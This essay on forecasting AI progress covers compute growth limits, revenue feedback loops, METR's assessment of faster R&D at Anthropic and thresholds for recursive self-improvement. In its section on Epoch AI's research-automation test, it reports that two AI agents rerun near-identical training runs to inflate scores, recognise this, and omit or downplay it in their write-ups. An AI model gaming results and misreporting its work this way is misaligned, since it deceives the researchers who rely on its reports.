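*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also extrapolates by date. Ho and colleagues found that frontier ability rose 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending this trend by three years gave an ability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, which they converted to a time horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). These are probably weeks of continuous time, because their conversion formula gives about 1,900 hours at 4.4 units, which is 11 weeks around the clock but 48 working weeks of 40 hours. Ho and colleagues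 warned that the forecast does not account for what drives the trend.

The forecast has held up so far. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on this scale and 20 points apart on the ECI, so 0.55 units a year is about 13 ECI points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and growth at that rate would give a score of 164 by September 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 that month.

Knowing about inputs can help a forecaster anticipate a change that past outputs don't reveal. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January 2026 update, predicted that the growth in time horizons of 10x a year would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute. In November 2026, METR still found growth of about 10x a year. The slowdown could come in 2027, but a forecaster who expected it in 2026 would have predicted too little progress.

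### What could slow the growth of compute

Chips currently provide about 1.49x more computation per dollar each year, so growing compute 5x a year requires spending to grow about 3.4x a year. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $40 billion. If that spending grew 3.4x a year for three years, it would reach $1.5 trillion a year, roughly a twentieth of the current US economy. If compute grew only 2.5x a year, spending would reach about $190 billion a year over the same period. Cunningham and colleagues cite forthcoming work by Basil Halperin on the possibility that AI investment will "run out of GDP" because the economy does not grow fast enough to pay for it.

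The supply of chips may limit growth sooner. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's total AI computing capacity grows about 3.3x a year. For training compute to grow 5x a year, the share of that capacity used by the largest training runs has to rise 1.5x a year, or about 3.5x in three years. That share can keep rising while a single run uses only a small part of the world's chips, but it can't rise indefinitely. Growth in total capacity should also slow if sales of new computing power keep growing at 2.5x a year, because new chips make up most of the stock.

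More money can't quickly increase the supply of AI compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and an advanced chip factory four to five, so much of the capacity available in 2028 depends on decisions that companies have already made. AI chips also need large amounts of fast memory, which different factories produce, so a memory shortage can limit the number of AI chips even if processor factories have spare capacity. A finished data centre is also of little use without enough electricity.

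Local opposition is another obstacle. It forced the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects cancelled over the previous three years were worth $85 billion. That is a little over two years of Anthropic's compute spending at its current rate, so cancellations alone have probably had only a modest effect on the industry as a whole.

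Financing could change fastest. Outside investors fund most of AI companies' spending, and they can withdraw much sooner than a new factory can open. The tightest of these limits determines how fast growth can be. If the supply of memory allowed 3x growth and electricity allowed 4x, building more power stations would not help until companies could get more memory.

### Revenue that pays for compute

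Better models can relax the financial limit by earning more money. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in an extended version of their model, where higher ability raises revenue, revenue pays for training compute, and compute raises ability again. The loop becomes self-sustaining if its strength exceeds 1, meaning that it can keep accelerating without help from any other source:

strength of revenue loop = growth in revenue per ECI point × ECI points gained from compute

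In this formula, growth is the increase in the natural logarithm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 2.7x more training compute, an increase of 1 in its logarithm, adds about 6.5 ECI points. Ignoring data, the loop would be self-sustaining if each additional point raised revenue by about 17%, an increase of about 0.15 in its logarithm.

Epoch AI estimates that AI companies' revenue grows around 3x a year. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports faster growth at the leading companies, from 3.2x in 2024 to 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. The table shows how strong the loop could be if the ECI frontier rises 14 points a year.

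| Revenue growth per year | Growth per ECI point | Greatest possible strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 8% | 0.5 |
| 4.7x | 12% | 0.7 |
| 8x | 16% | 0.97 |

The true strength is probably well below these values, because the calculation assumes that better models caused all of the growth. Revenue would also have risen as more people learned to use existing models. The calculation also assumes that a company can buy more compute without raising its price. A single company can get more chips by outbidding its rivals, but the industry as a whole can't buy more than factories produce. For a year or two, revenue may therefore determine which companies get the chips, and only later have much effect on the total supply.

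Expectations can also drive the loop. Investors pay for compute because they expect better models to earn more later, so compute can grow well ahead of revenue. If investors become less optimistic, compute growth can slow even while revenue is still rising.

### Faster progress at Anthropic

AI might also speed up progress by helping with AI research, which does not have to wait for new data centres. The most detailed evidence is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

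METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3x or 3x. Its main evidence was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1x to 2.9x.

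METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but considered this figure very uncertain and thought other causes had probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2 ÷ 1.2).

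Outsiders can't check the central conclusion. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers advance faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a full version might not have settled the question.

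METR also found a smaller acceleration when it included models from all developers, with progress only 1.4 times as fast. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Todd suggests that AECI might also differ from Epoch AI's index because Anthropic's version probably contains more coding and agent tasks.

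Epoch AI's public scores suggest that part of Anthropic's acceleration was catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose 14.4 points in the 14 months to August 2025 and 18.1 points in the following ten months, about 1.8 times as fast. But Anthropic began those ten months 5.6 points behind OpenAI. The best score from any company rose only 12.5 points over the same ten months, close to its usual rate. Someone forecasting that score therefore has little reason yet to double the rate of progress they assume.

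A forecast based only on compute would have missed the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, which happened without faster growth in its training compute. This does not show that Anthropic could have kept up the pace with less compute, since its supply was still growing quickly.

### How much research AI can do alone

A company can speed up its research considerably even if AI can't do whole projects. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 60 of them for writing code and running experiments, and AI makes that part ten times as fast. The project then takes 46 days, so research is about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that part instantly, the other 40 days of work would remain, so research could be at most 2.5 times as fast.

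Evidence on how much AI speeds up research is inconsistent. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) calculated from code output that researchers might be more than twice as productive, but cautioned that AI may write longer code than people do or produce code of little value. Anthropic has estimated that the effect on its overall research is well below 2x. METR's and Anthropic's estimates could both be right, because research also depends on compute, which AI assistance does not increase.

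Controlled tests have not settled how much AI changes developers' speed. In early 2025, METR found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they used AI. In a later update, METR (2026) says AI probably speeds them up more now, but the new data are only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut the pay it offered, which may have changed who took part. It also struggled to measure time for people who ran several agents at once.

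In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI agents could do a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a post-training method. It then compared their results with those of a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35%, but its method made training much slower and appeared to copy existing techniques. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. According to their records, they recognised that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them.

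Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training also failed to match it. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, and Fable 5.1 tried to use it but gave up after several poor results. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still bottlenecks.

The test sets a high standard because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, while most of human researchers' ideas fail. The test also covers only one problem. Still, the result fits METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. AI seems to be speeding up human researchers more than replacing them.

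### How strong the research loop would have to be

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's contribution to research would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, with no growth in human staff or compute. In their main model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The strength of this loop is the product of three quantities:

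strength = return to research × added research effort per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They put both at 3x a year, which makes the return 1. For the last factor they again use 6.5, assuming that a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises ability as much as an equal increase in training compute. The loop is then self-sustaining if each ECI point adds about 15% to research effort. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

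Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure by comparing Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. The two models are 16 points apart. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9% per point. The survey figure is very likely too high, so the true gain per point may be lower.

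The numbers in this calculation are slightly inconsistent. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency 3x, a gain of 6.5 ECI points per unit of log effective compute implies a rise of 18 points a year, but the observed rise is 14. Lowering 6.5 to 5.2 removes the discrepancy and raises the threshold from 15% to 19%. If algorithmic efficiency instead grows 10x a year, as Anson Ho has estimated, the same correction gives a threshold of 13%. The conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining holds with either change.

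A weaker loop can still matter. At 9% per point, its strength in the original calculation is 0.56, which would eventually more than double the growth of algorithmic efficiency if staff and compute kept growing. The loop is likely to get stronger as AI becomes more useful for research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

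Forecasters had considered a large acceleration unlikely. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would begin growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with a strong track record) gave 8%. METR's later assessment of Anthropic includes a tripled rate of progress in its plausible range, but that rate is for benchmark scores at one company.

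### Whether compute would limit the loop

Those who expect compute to limit the loop point out that researchers have to test their ideas. If a company runs ten times as many AI researchers on the same number of experiment chips, each researcher has a tenth as much compute. Some algorithms also become more valuable only as training runs grow. Cunningham and colleagues add that agents may quickly use up the easy improvements.

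Slow progress in one part of training can also limit overall progress. Suppose two processes each use half of the compute for training, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process a hundred times as efficient reduces the total compute needed by just under half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

On the other side, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments and more AI researchers, and companies can move compute from other uses to research. METR found that progress at Anthropic had accelerated without faster growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

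Moving compute to coding agents can help only for a limited time. If they used 0.1% of OpenAI's research compute before the 100-fold increase, they would use 10% after it, and a second increase of that size would be impossible. Higher revenue could pay for more chips, but factories and data centres take years to build. Compute therefore seems more likely to limit how long an acceleration lasts than to prevent it from starting.

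The main uncertainty is still how much researchers can learn from small experiments. METR's evidence does not settle this, because it comes from a company whose compute was still growing quickly.

Recent output growth, with some allowance for feedback, is a reasonable guide to the next year because most of the chips for that period already exist or are on order. Forecasts for 2029 and beyond depend much more on the supply of compute, and extending a trend by date would hide the assumption about that supply.

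### When a combined index adds nothing

It may seem that forecasters could do better by combining compute, efficiency, cost, benchmark scores and time horizons into one index. An index contains only what its parts contain, so its main benefit is to average out measurement errors. How much this helps depends on how independent the errors are. If n series have errors of the same variance, σ², and each pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

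σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

With ten series and a correlation of 0.8, the variance falls by only 18%, so the ten are about as informative as 1.2 independent series. If one driver determines every series exactly, any one of them is as informative as the whole index.

Forecasters who count trends with the same driver as independent evidence will be too confident. Suppose a steady trend is twice as likely to appear when fast progress will continue as when it is about to slow. Starting from even odds, six independent trends would raise the odds of continued fast progress to 64 to 1, but six measures of the same driver would raise them only to 2 to 1. Some AI series, such as the ECI and METR's time horizons, also overlap because of how they are built.

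A combined index can hide the changes that matter most to a forecast. If growth in training compute fell from 5x to 2.5x a year while growth in algorithmic efficiency rose from 3x to 6x, effective compute would still grow 15x a year, but keeping that pace would now depend on algorithmic efficiency continuing to grow 6x a year. Tracking the two series separately would show this shift.
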